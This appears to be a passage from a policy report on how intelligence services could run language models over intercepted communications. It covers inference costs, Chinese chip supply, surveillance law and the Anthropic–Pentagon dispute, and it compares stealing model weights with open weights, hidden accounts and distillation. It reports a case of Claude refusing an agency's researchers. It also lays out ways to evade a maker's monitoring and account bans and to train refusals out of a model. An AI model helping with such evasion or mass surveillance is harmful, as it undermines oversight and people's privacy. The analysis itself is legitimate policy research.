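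The advantage would be uneven, though. A lookup, such as finding every call from one phone in May, takes one or two steps, and a domestic model is adequate. For questions that depend on finding one particular message, the limit is usually the search index and the quality of the transcripts, and giving the agent a new model changes neither. An agent also has to judge whether a passage is relevant at nearly every step, and Gienapp and colleagues found no clear benefit from a bigger model for that skill. A frontier model should therefore help most with questions that take many steps over free text, where the agent has to notice that "the guest" in one call is the cousin in an email, and to drop unproductive leads.

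A service could test the models itself instead of relying on this reasoning. Its closed cases provide questions with known answers, such as who ran a smuggling route that the police later broke up. Engineers could remove the final reports from a copy of the archive, ask the domestic agent these questions and count how often it was right. About 100 questions per model would be enough to detect a gap as wide as 36% against 60%, but reliably telling 60% from 66% takes about 1,000, and few services have that many solved cases with a clear answer.

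A model that the service is considering stealing is harder to test, because it doesn't have the model yet. The service could rent the commercial version and try it on invented archives or on public ones, such as files released in court cases, without showing the company any secrets. If the rented model did no better than the open one, the service would not need to steal it.

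## What it costs to run a model over an archive

A service has to pay to run a model whether the model is stolen or free. The cost depends mostly on how much text the model reads, which is fixed for an archive on a disk but keeps growing for incoming calls.

### Tokens, prices and machine time

The size of the job is the number of items multiplied by their average length:

tokens = items × tokens per item

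Companies that rent out models charge by the token, with separate prices for input (the text the model reads) and output (the text it writes). Output costs roughly two to five times as much per token.

cost = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

A service with its own hardware pays in machine time instead:

machine time = tokens / throughput

Throughput is the number of tokens that one accelerator, a chip built to run AI models, can process per second. Few agencies would send intercepts to a rented model, but rental prices are a useful estimate of the cost because companies publish them. These prices include the company's profit, so a thief running the same model on their own chips might pay much less.

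Speed also costs money. An accelerator gets the most work done when it handles many texts at once, but then it produces each one more slowly. In an example from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cuts each chip's total from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. A service can choose the slow setting for an archive because nobody is waiting for each result. Companies that rent out models offer a similar choice, and both Anthropic and OpenAI halve their prices for work that can wait.

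### Reading a stolen trove once

The background-investigation files stolen from OPM covered 21.5 million people. If each person's file is 10,000 tokens long, or about 7,500 words, and the model writes 300 tokens about each one, enough for a table row and a line of explanation, it would read 215 billion tokens and write 6.45 billion. Both lengths are guesses, and the number of files is a little high because not all 21.5 million people were applicants.

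The next table applies four published prices to that job. The price for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a fairly small open-weight model, comes from Doubleword, which hosts open models and offers this rate to customers who can wait up to 24 hours. The price for V4 Pro, DeepSeek's larger open model, is the off-peak rate in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* from September 2026. The discounted rates for the two frontier models come from Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

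| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Reading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | $0.05 / $0.09 | $10,750 | $580 | $11,300 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $0.66 / $1.98 | $141,900 | $12,800 | $154,700 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $430,000 | $64,500 | $494,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $5 / $25 | $1,075,000 | $161,300 | $1,236,300 |

DeepSeek itself charges $0.22 for V4 Flash's input, more than four times Doubleword's price. But Doubleword's price looks realistic, because Anthropic charges $0.05 for input to its own small model, Haiku 5.5, at the discounted rate.

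If the model reasoned at length and wrote 2,000 tokens per file, Astra's bill would rise to $2.15 million and V4 Flash's to about $14,600. Newer Claude models also split text into more tokens. According to MetaCTO's *Claude API Pricing 2026*, a blog post by a software firm, a million of their tokens hold about 555,000 words, compared with 750,000 for older Claude models, which would add about 35% to the cost of reading the archive with the newer ones. Even so, almost any state could afford the one-time cost of the most expensive of these options.

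A service could process the trove on its own chips in days. In December 2026, DeepSeek published speeds for its newer V4.1 Flash on the Ascend 950DT, Huawei's latest AI chip. One card reads 26,030 tokens a second and writes about 6,800, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. At those rates, one card would take 107 days to process the trove. DeepSeek runs the model on groups of 64 cards, and one group would finish in under two days.

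DeepSeek's revenue figures give a similar estimate. DeepSeek says each card earns $17.60 an hour at off-peak prices, according to Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. Processing the trove would cost about $51,600 at the V4 Flash prices in DeepSeek's September list, or 122 days of one card's earnings. The two estimates agree partly by chance, because V4.1 Flash may have a different price and much of DeepSeek's traffic is repeated text that takes little computing. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) gives a less optimistic independent estimate, that 16,000 Ascend chips running mostly V4 Flash could handle 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day in practice. At that rate the 64 cards would need three to five days.

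Older hardware would also work, but more slowly. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running the model on one server with four AMD MI250 accelerators, which are several generations behind the newest. The server appears to have processed long texts at about 10,000 tokens a second, so it would take about eight months to process the trove.

### A stream that never stops

Suppose a service records a million calls an hour, the goal reported for Unit 8200's archive, and each call lasts three minutes. At 150 words a minute, a call is 450 words, or about 600 tokens in English and possibly more in Arabic. At 600 tokens a call, the 24 million calls recorded each day come to 14.4 billion tokens of transcript. Suppose also that the model answers with 20 tokens per call, enough for a grade and a short label. It has to read the analyst's instructions with each request, but putting 20 calls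 in each request keeps the number of instruction tokens per call small.

| Model | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | $760 | $0.28 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $10,500 | $3.8 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $33,600 | $12.3 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | $84,000 | $30.7 million |

Every 15 days, processing the stream with Astra costs as much as processing the whole OPM trove once. A large agency could afford the $31 million a year, but a small country's service probably couldn't. Processing the same material with the small model costs about a hundredth as much. These prices are for customers who can wait, and calls that need sorting within minutes would cost twice as much with Opus or Astra.

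Analysts will also think of questions that the first reading didn't cover. Rereading a year of calls, about 5.3 trillion tokens, would cost around $260,000 with V4 Flash and $26 million with Astra. A service that can afford only one reading has to choose all its questions beforehand.

Text messages use far fewer tokens. The 10 million messages a day in the triage example, at 30 words each, come to 400 million tokens, which Astra could grade for about $7,000 a day, or $2.6 million a year. In that example, cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% freed 375 analysts, who would cost $37.5 million a year at an assumed $100,000 each. A frontier model that cut false alarms that much would easily pay for itself on text messages, but the relevance tests provide no evidence of an improvement that large.

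The service also has to transcribe the calls first, which may take more hardware than reading the transcripts. A million three-minute calls an hour is 1.2 million hours of audio a day. Assuming one accelerator can transcribe 200 hours of audio in an hour, the service needs 250 of them running day and night. V4 Flash could read the transcripts on 7 chips at DeepSeek's published speeds, or on 14 to 22 by Cunningham's estimate. The choice of language model would then hardly affect the size of the data centre unless the service picked a very large model.

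### What a very large model needs

A model's weights have to fit into the accelerators' memory. At one byte per weight, a model with 1.6 trillion weights takes up 1,600 gigabytes. Huawei's Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes per chip, so the service needs 13 chips just to hold the weights, not counting the memory needed for the text.

The model's speed depends on how many of its parameters, or weights, it uses for each token. Most large models are now mixtures of experts, which consist of many parts and use only a few of them for each token. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion at a time, according to TrendForce, a market-research firm. The other parameter counts in the next table come from Doubleword and Cunningham. The last column is based on Cunningham's throughput estimates. The figure for Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is also calculated by assuming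 that the work grows in proportion to the parameters used.

| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | 910C chips needed to hold it | Ascend chips for the call stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 3 | 14–22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 13 | 50–77 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 22 | about 105–165 |

In practice, operators use more chips than the minimum, because a model spread thinly over slow connections wastes time moving data. Cunningham considers a supernode, 384 Ascend chips wired together to work as one machine, about the right size for DeepSeek's V4 models. It draws roughly half a megawatt. By his estimates, one supernode running V4 Pro could read the whole OPM trove in two to three days, using about $4,000 of electricity at an assumed ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

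OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the size of their models, so outsiders can't do the same calculation for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's discounted input price is about eight times V4 Pro's off-peak price. If a stolen model took ten times as much computing as V4 Pro, a cautious guess, the call stream would need 500 to 770 chips, or about two supernodes. One supernode would process the trove in three or four weeks.

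A stolen model would also have to run on whatever chips the thief owns, and American companies don't write software for Huawei's. Chinese developers do this work for their own models. TrendForce reported that Huawei and three other Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's V4 running on their hardware the day it came out, and DeepSeek has now published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips. A thief would have to write the equivalent in secret. It could start from vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, but according to *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), the Ascend version is a separate codebase with only some of the Nvidia version's features, and these vary by release. The work would probably take good engineers months, and longer for a model with an unusual design.

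### China's chips in 2026

China, the state people most often have in mind when they discuss stolen weights, was short of AI chips all year. Huawei's Ascend 910C had sold out by late August, according to Liang's *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (2026), and domestic chips still couldn't fully replace Nvidia's H200. Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026) reported that in September Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because Chinese customers wanted more than it could make. Orders rose again after the United States tightened its export controls in November. By December some companies that had recently ordered the 950DT faced a wait until the second half of 2027, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026).

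Nvidia still had 34% of the Chinese market and Huawei 28%, according to IDC figures in Lupa.cz's *Opačný efekt sankcí, Čína vytvořila vlastní AI čipy a podíl Nvidie klesá*. Rental prices went up too. In June, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed V4 Flash at $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output. By September the off-peak prices were $0.22 and $0.66, though DeepSeek had improved the model in between.

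AI companies are the main competitors for these chips. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the 950DT at a single site, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, wrote in October that the company "cannot buy the compute it needs". It needs chips to serve customers, generate training material for its next model and run tests. Banks, telephone operators, hospitals and schools are also buying Ascend systems, and UDN reported that Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes of the 910C.

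Those supernodes hold about 384,000 chips, at 384 each. The call stream would take at most 22 chips with V4 Flash. With a stolen model ten times as heavy to run as V4 Pro, it would take perhaps 770, which is about two supernodes, or 0.2% of the total. Cunningham estimated DeepSeek's paid traffic at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, and the stream would add at most half a percent to that. A state that wanted two supernodes for its intelligence service could surely take them from another customer's order.

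A service reading a hundred times as many calls would need 1,400 to 2,200 chips to run V4 Flash, or 50,000 to 77,000 to run the heavy model, which is up to half the number planned for DeepSeek's whole site. The chip shortage would rule out a project of that size unless the service valued its archive above the country's leading AI company.

Chinese chips are at least better suited to running models than to training them. Cunningham estimated that one Nvidia GB300 chip does the work of three to five Ascends when running models, and of eight to ten when training a frontier model. American controls also affect running models less than training them. The November rule requires data centres to get a licence before renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients. Jia Zijian, who runs a Chinese education company, told AFP that firms that only use AI models had hardly felt the rule, according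 to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. An intelligence service running a model over its archive is in much the same position.

### A small model first, then a large one

Engineers call the pair of filters in the triage example a cascade. If the small model passes on a share f of the text to the large one, the reading cost is:

cost per token = small model's price + f × large model's price

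At $0.05 per million input tokens for V4 Flash and $5 for Astra, with V4 Flash passing on 1% of the text (f = 1%), the total is $0.10 per million tokens in the archive, half of it for Astra. Using Astra alone would cost fifty times as much. If V4 Flash passed on 5%, Astra's share of the cost would be five times V4 Flash's, and from there on the total would depend almost entirely on how much text V4 Flash passes on.

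The large model should also get the callers' other conversations, which raises the cost. Suppose that for each of the 240,000 calls the small model passes on each day, the large model reads 10,000 tokens of context and writes a 500-token explanation.

| Arrangement for the call stream | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash alone | $760 | $0.28 million |
| V4 Flash, then V4 Pro on the top 1% | $2,600 | $0.94 million |
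| V4 Flash, then Opus 5.5 on the top 1% | $6,800 | $2.5 million |
| V4 Flash, then Astra on the top 1% | $15,800 | $5.8 million |
| Astra alone, without the extra context | $84,000 | $30.7 million |

The cascade with Astra costs less than a fifth as much as Astra alone, although Astra reads about 17 times as much text about each call that reaches it. Some of the savings could pay for checking a sample of the calls that V4 Flash discards.

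By Cunningham's estimates, the second reading would take 8 to 13 chips with V4 Pro, or 85 to 130 with a stolen model ten times as heavy. V4 Pro needs 13 chips just to fit into memory, so a service that owns that minimum already has about enough. Buying a more efficient model of the same size would not reduce the number of chips it needs.

An agent answering analysts' questions is a much smaller load. Suppose one question takes 50 steps, the text in the agent's window grows steadily to 80,000 tokens, and the agent writes 500 tokens per step. The model processes the whole window again at every step, so it takes in 2 million tokens altogether, and the question costs about $21 at Astra's full price. Most of that text is the same from one step to the next, and OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal price for text the model has already processed, which lowers the cost to around $4. A thousand questions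 a day would cost about $1.6 million a year. A service running a stolen model on its own chips could answer them during office hours and leave the less urgent flagged calls for the night.

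## Laws and company rules on using AI to read bulk data

An intelligence service that can afford the chips to run a large language model, and gets its tools lawfully, still has to follow the model supplier's terms and its own country's laws on whose messages it may collect, search and keep. Companies rarely discuss their terms for government customers in public, but in 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fought in court over Anthropic's terms.

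### What Anthropic accepted and refused

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Talks on how the military could use Claude broke down the following winter. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

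Anthropic agreed to let the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, use its technology on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the law behind much of the agency's eavesdropping. But it refused to allow the bulk collection and analysis of unclassified commercial data on Americans. This account comes from the New York Times, as summarized by Bang and Gallagher in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance*. Neither side answered their requests for comment.

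So the company accepted work on intercepts, which are subject to court oversight and rules on searching, and refused work on purchased records such as phone locations and browsing histories. US agencies treat these records as publicly available information that they can analyse without a warrant. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in February that AI can assemble scattered, harmless-looking records into a picture of anyone's life, and that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI.

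The Pentagon dismissed the company's conditions as "ideological whims". It argued, more seriously, that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a military operation. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote to Amodei and the heads of three rival companies to ask whether they prohibit government customers from analysing commercial data. A supplier that accepts "all lawful purposes" places no limits on use beyond the law.

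### The supply-chain label

On 3 March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, barred Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain under two statutes. The government had normally reserved such bans for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin struck down one of the designations on 27 August as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Her order did not force the Pentagon to buy anything. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a customer can reject a vendor's terms, but the government can't use other powers to punish the vendor for its refusal.

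On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The first statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the second covers "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant harm. The government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the second statute also required malicious intent.

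According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), during the case the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its model for government customers, Claude Gov, after deployment. The majority relied instead on the fact that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. Once a copy runs on an agency's own machines without updates, its maker can influence it only through what it learned in training, which would also carry over to a stolen copy.

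Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The same day the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Freedom Bunker's repost of the interview, also cited CNBC's report that the military had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

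### Whether a machine can search a message

In the triage example, the best filter read 10 million messages a day and showed analysts 1,900. It is unclear whether a service using such a filter has examined every message it intercepted or only those its analysts saw.

The agencies argue that sorting by machine means people see fewer innocent messages. By this measure, a model that raises fewer false alarms is less intrusive, so an agency could cite privacy as a reason to get the best model available.

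One reply is that a model can also reveal things about innocent people that no human reader would have noticed. The British defence think tank RUSI lists the ability to find connections that people would miss among AI's benefits for intelligence agencies, but warns that it could raise additional privacy concerns. Another reply is that making data easier to read encourages wider reading. In 2025 Computer Weekly reported on research into British attitudes to human and machine intrusion, and on the concern that AI could let investigations cover far more people than before. Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023) wrote a report for the Alan Turing Institute on the privacy intrusion that automated analysis can cause.

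In a 2021 case about British bulk interception, the European Court of Human Rights described interception as a gradual process in which the interference with privacy grows as material moves from collection to selection to an analyst. On that view, reading by a machine interferes with privacy, but less than reading by a person.

American rules depend heavily on the word "collected". *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman) explains that information generally counts as collected when part of an agency receives it, but not if it merely passes through a system or if someone views it without saving or using it. That leaves room for agencies to filter out irrelevant material before the privacy rules apply. If a model read traffic as it passed through a system and kept only what it flagged, the discarded messages might therefore fall outside the rules, even though the model had read them in full.

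Courts have paid more attention to searches of stored messages. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled on the case of Agron Hasbajrami, a US resident convicted of attempting to support terrorists. It held that searching messages the government already has is a separate event from collecting them under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. A trial judge then found that warrantless searches of this kind violated the amendment, according to Common Dreams' *Boosting Reform Calls, Judge Finds FISA Section 702 Backdoor Searches Unconstitutional*. The government argues that it needs no warrant because it collected the messages lawfully.

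The most relevant ruling is still secret. On 17 March 2026 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises this collection, found that filtering search results down to one American's messages amounted to a search of that person, and it ordered the agencies to rebuild their filters, the New York Times reported. The law required the government to publish the ruling or a summary by 13 September, but by late October it had done neither, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling*. The Justice Department was reportedly appealing. The same reasoning would probably cover a language model that picked out one American's messages, though the filters in this case were not language models.

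### Section 702 and the rules that assume a human reader

The messages in these cases come from Section 702 of FISA, which lets agencies collect the communications of chosen foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Americans' messages to those foreigners end up in the same databases. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, a day after the House of Representatives rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. Collection continues because the surveillance court had already approved it until 17 March 2027. In late November Congress had still not renewed the law, and supporters wanted to attach it to a larger bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*.

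The lawyer Faiza Patel is the best-known critic of using language models on this material. In Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, which she published in 2026, she argues that they weaken three rules meant to protect Americans:

- **Retention.** Agencies are supposed to delete most information about Americans after five years unless a senior official approves keeping it for an intelligence purpose. A model could write those justifications by the million. At a minute each, an official would need about eight working years to read a million of them.
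- **Masking.** Intelligence reports replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and anyone who wants the name has to make a request, which the agency logs. A model might work out the name from the other details without any request.
- **Queries.** The rules apply when an analyst types an American's name or e-mail address, and the system records the term. A model that matches on meaning could answer a question about who is organizing a protest without anyone typing a name.

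Defenders of Section 702 point to better compliance. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a staff report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found that the FBI followed its query rules 98.5% of the time. The staff report also found that the FBI's searches for Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025. At that compliance rate, about 110 of the 2025 searches would have broken the rules.

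But a compliance rate covers only logged searches. Critics argue in Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that staff at the FBI, CIA and NSA used filter tools to pull up Americans' messages without logging these as queries. The Justice Department now treats each use of the FBI's filter as several separate queries. Agencies could similarly log the messages a language model retrieves as well as the words an analyst types. This would answer much of Patel's third point, but not the second, because a model that guesses a masked name may not retrieve anything.

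Patel also doubts that analysts can trace a model's statements to their sources, as intelligence standards require. An agent that cites record identifiers, like the one in the Abu Samir example, partly addresses this concern. She mentions this kind of design, but says nobody has shown how well it works in intelligence.

Executive Order 12333, the presidential order that governs most American spying abroad, lets agencies collect data in bulk without naming a target, and no court supervises them. In one programme, the NSA recorded almost every mobile call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. A language model used on such an archive would be subject to looser rules than one used on Section 702 material, because the executive branch writes and enforces the rules itself.

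Patel's earlier article, *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026), is about purchased data, the material Anthropic refused to work on. She fears that the Pentagon could use commercial language models against Americans. An agency can build an archive of purchased data without intercepting anything, so the rules on interception give little protection.

### Training a model on protected data

In November 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees US intelligence agencies, issued interim guidance on AI models. Under it, an agency that buys a commercial model has not "collected" the personal data in the model's training data, but an agency that fine-tunes a model on protected data, such as information about Americans, has to follow the usual rules on searching, keeping and sharing that data.

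Feldman argues that these rules make no sense for a model. An agency can find a record in a database and delete it after five years, but training a model on that record adjusts billions of weights, and no particular weight holds it. He expects cautious agencies to conclude that they can't adapt models in-house, and to buy general commercial models instead, which are harder to inspect or secure. He proposes legal protection for models built with verifiable privacy safeguards, and rules that treat learning from information differently from storing it.

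Models sometimes repeat passages from their training data, so one that an agency had fine-tuned on intercepts could reveal something about an American. Feldman thinks engineers can manage this risk by adding noise during training, filtering the output and testing the model before use. These measures reduce the risk, but an agency would find it hard to prove that they had eliminated it.

This rule affects how useful a domestic model can be. In the tests on Hindi customer-service calls, a small model trained on private recordings beat a much larger general one. If lawyers stop an American agency from training on its own intercepts, it loses that advantage, and a stronger off-the-shelf model becomes more valuable to it. The agency could still connect a model to a searchable archive, as in the agent example, because this doesn't change the weights. Search would help the model answer questions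 but do little to improve its understanding of a dialect.

The rule covers only information about Americans, not every foreign call. But a service that collects in bulk can rarely be sure that no American is on the line.

### Britain's Investigatory Powers Act

Britain put most of its surveillance powers into one law, the Investigatory Powers Act, in November 2016. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said in *Security Minister speech at the IPCO Conference* (Jarvis, 2026) that the Act's powers were keeping millions of people safe and that independent oversight was integral to it.

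Privacy International argued the same month that the Act leaves serious gaps where AI is involved. It also found that the agencies can get exemptions from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law. It wants a ban on some uses of AI, especially automated decision-making. It has little evidence of how the agencies use AI, but its finding about the exemptions rests on the law itself.

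Britain has also loosened its rules on some large datasets. The *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (Anderson, 2023) endorsed a "light touch" regime for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, and Parliament adopted one in 2024. Much as with purchased data in the United States, the problem is that each dataset may reveal little about anyone, but a model becomes useful by combining many of them.

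### Which limits a stolen model escapes

The next table compares the limits on a frontier model that a service rents, one it steals and a domestic one.

| Limit | Rented frontier model | Stolen frontier model | Domestic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's terms of use | apply | no practical effect | at most a download licence, which is hard to enforce against a spy agency |
| Monitoring and bans | possible if the company or a cloud provider runs the model | none | none |
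| Refusals learned in training | apply, unless the maker relaxes them | apply until the thief trains them away | apply until the service trains them away |
| The home government's supply-chain rules | apply | apply | apply |
| Home law on collecting, searching and keeping messages | applies | applies | applies |

An intelligence service that steals a model or downloads an open one avoids obstacles it could face when renting, such as Anthropic's account bans and Microsoft's cut-off of Unit 8200.

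Supply-chain rules can limit which models a lawful service may use. *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (Howard and Lerman, 2026) reports that the US government had restricted DeepSeek by December 2026. If the restrictions cover downloaded weights, American agencies can't use one of the strongest open models in Tencent's translation tests. They could still use American open models such as Gemma, which did much worse in low-resource languages, or rent a closed model from a company whose terms they accept. A Chinese service wouldn't face this restriction.

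Stealing a model does not change the domestic laws that bind an intelligence service. An American analyst searching Section 702 data for one American's messages must follow the same query rules whether the model was stolen or downloaded. Where the law puts few limits on a service, it also puts few on the service's use of a domestic model, so stealing another model gives it no legal advantage.

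## Choosing between a stolen model and a domestic one

Since stealing a model brings no legal advantage, a service would need a better reason to do it, and the obvious one is quality. But theft competes with several other ways of getting a strong model. A service can:

- steal the weights of a frontier model
- download open weights
- rent a closed model from a company at home
- rent a foreign model through hidden accounts
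- distil a foreign model, by training its own model on the foreign one's answers, or wait for a company at home to do it

American agencies can rent the strongest closed models from domestic companies. Stealing a model therefore makes sense mainly for intelligence services in other countries, and most of the public evidence concerns China.

| Route | Quality | Delay behind the frontier | Who else can see the material | Upkeep | Reason for distrust |
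|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal weights | the best model the thief can reach, perhaps an unreleased one | none on the day of the theft, more every month after | nobody | writing the serving software, and a new theft for each update | someone may have altered the copy |
| Download open weights | the best free model | roughly four to ten months, depending on the test | nobody | installing a new free version every few months | the maker may have trained in a slant |
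| Rent a closed model at home | in China, about the same as the best free model | about the same | the company, and anyone to whom it passes requests | the company does it | the service has only the company's word |
| Hidden accounts abroad | the best model on sale | none | the foreign company and any reseller | replacing banned accounts | the company may be watching |
| Distil a foreign model | part of the foreign model's skill, on the subjects the distiller asks about | months of collecting answers and training | the foreign company sees the questions, which need not contain secrets | a new campaign for each generation | the new model copies the old one's mistakes |

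### No known theft of frontier weights

Nobody has publicly shown that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model. The closest thing in the news is a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 on how exposed the weights are. Two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research organization, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Reuters could not verify the report.

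Defences at that level may stop criminals but not skilled hackers working for a state, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that it was well below what they would need against China. Anthropic had conceded in its August risk report that its measures would not stop government hackers using advanced techniques, and that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. Rosen thinks the companies would have to cut systems off from outside networks and restrict their own employees' access, which could slow their research.

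A successful theft might well stay secret, because the thief has no reason to announce it and the victim may not notice. Copying a model as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro over a 100-megabit connection would take about a day and a half, and a company would have to watch its outgoing traffic closely to catch it. So the lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried or succeeded.

### What distillation takes

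US officials have publicly accused Chinese companies of distillation, which people often confuse with stealing weights. A distiller trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, which cover only what the distiller asked about, and never gets the stronger model's weights. The distiller can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's attempts.

Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) that three Chinese laboratories had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek accounted for over 150,000 of these exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and MiniMax for over 13 million. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

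Later campaigns were larger. Lawfare reported that Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June 2026. In September, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, peaking at nearly three million a day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The two periods overlap, so the totals can't be added together.

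The US government has backed the accusations. The White House said in an April memo that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In September the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA said in a joint advisory that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026).

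It is hard to tell how much the companies gained. Anthropic says that the progress of Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on what they extracted, but it sells the model they were copying and argues for tighter chip controls, so it has a stake in the answer. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which favours sanctions, concedes that outsiders can't easily measure the benefit of any one campaign. All three campaigns in the February report included work on reasoning or agent skills, and Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on tool use. An agent needs those skills to search an archive, so distillation may improve a Chinese service more at archive search than at translation.

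If a domestic company distils a foreign model and publishes the result, a spy agency can download it instead of running such a campaign itself.

The agency could still distil on a small scale for its own use. It could invent a million messages in the style of its intercepts and ask a frontier model to grade each one for relevance and explain the grade. At 300 tokens in and 300 out per message, this would cost about $3,600 at Anthropic's discounted price for Claude Opus 5.5. The agency could then train a small domestic filter on the answers without sending any real intercepts abroad. But the quality of the invented messages would limit the filter, and real intercepts marked by linguists would probably be better training data.

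Distillation can also teach a model to avoid subjects the agency needs it to handle. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from those subjects. A police unit that wants to use a model trained this way to read dissidents' writing would have to check that it still handles the subject properly. If it doesn't, the unit could retrain a downloaded model, but would have to ask the company to change a hosted one.

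### Who else sees the intercepts

A service that uses hidden accounts can immediately use the best model on sale, but the foreign company can see what the service uploads. Most of what outsiders know about the Claude users who sorted stolen mail and profiled Uyghurs comes from Anthropic's ability to see their uploads.

The volume of an archive would also make it hard to hide. At 20 calls per request, the 24 million calls a day in the cost example would take 1.2 million requests a day, about 40% of the peak of the Alibaba-linked campaign, which Anthropic noticed. Accounts also have to be replaced. Anthropic describes a criminal group that used one stolen access key for roughly three weeks. Resellers can supply customers for longer, and one ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, but the reseller then has access to the material too.

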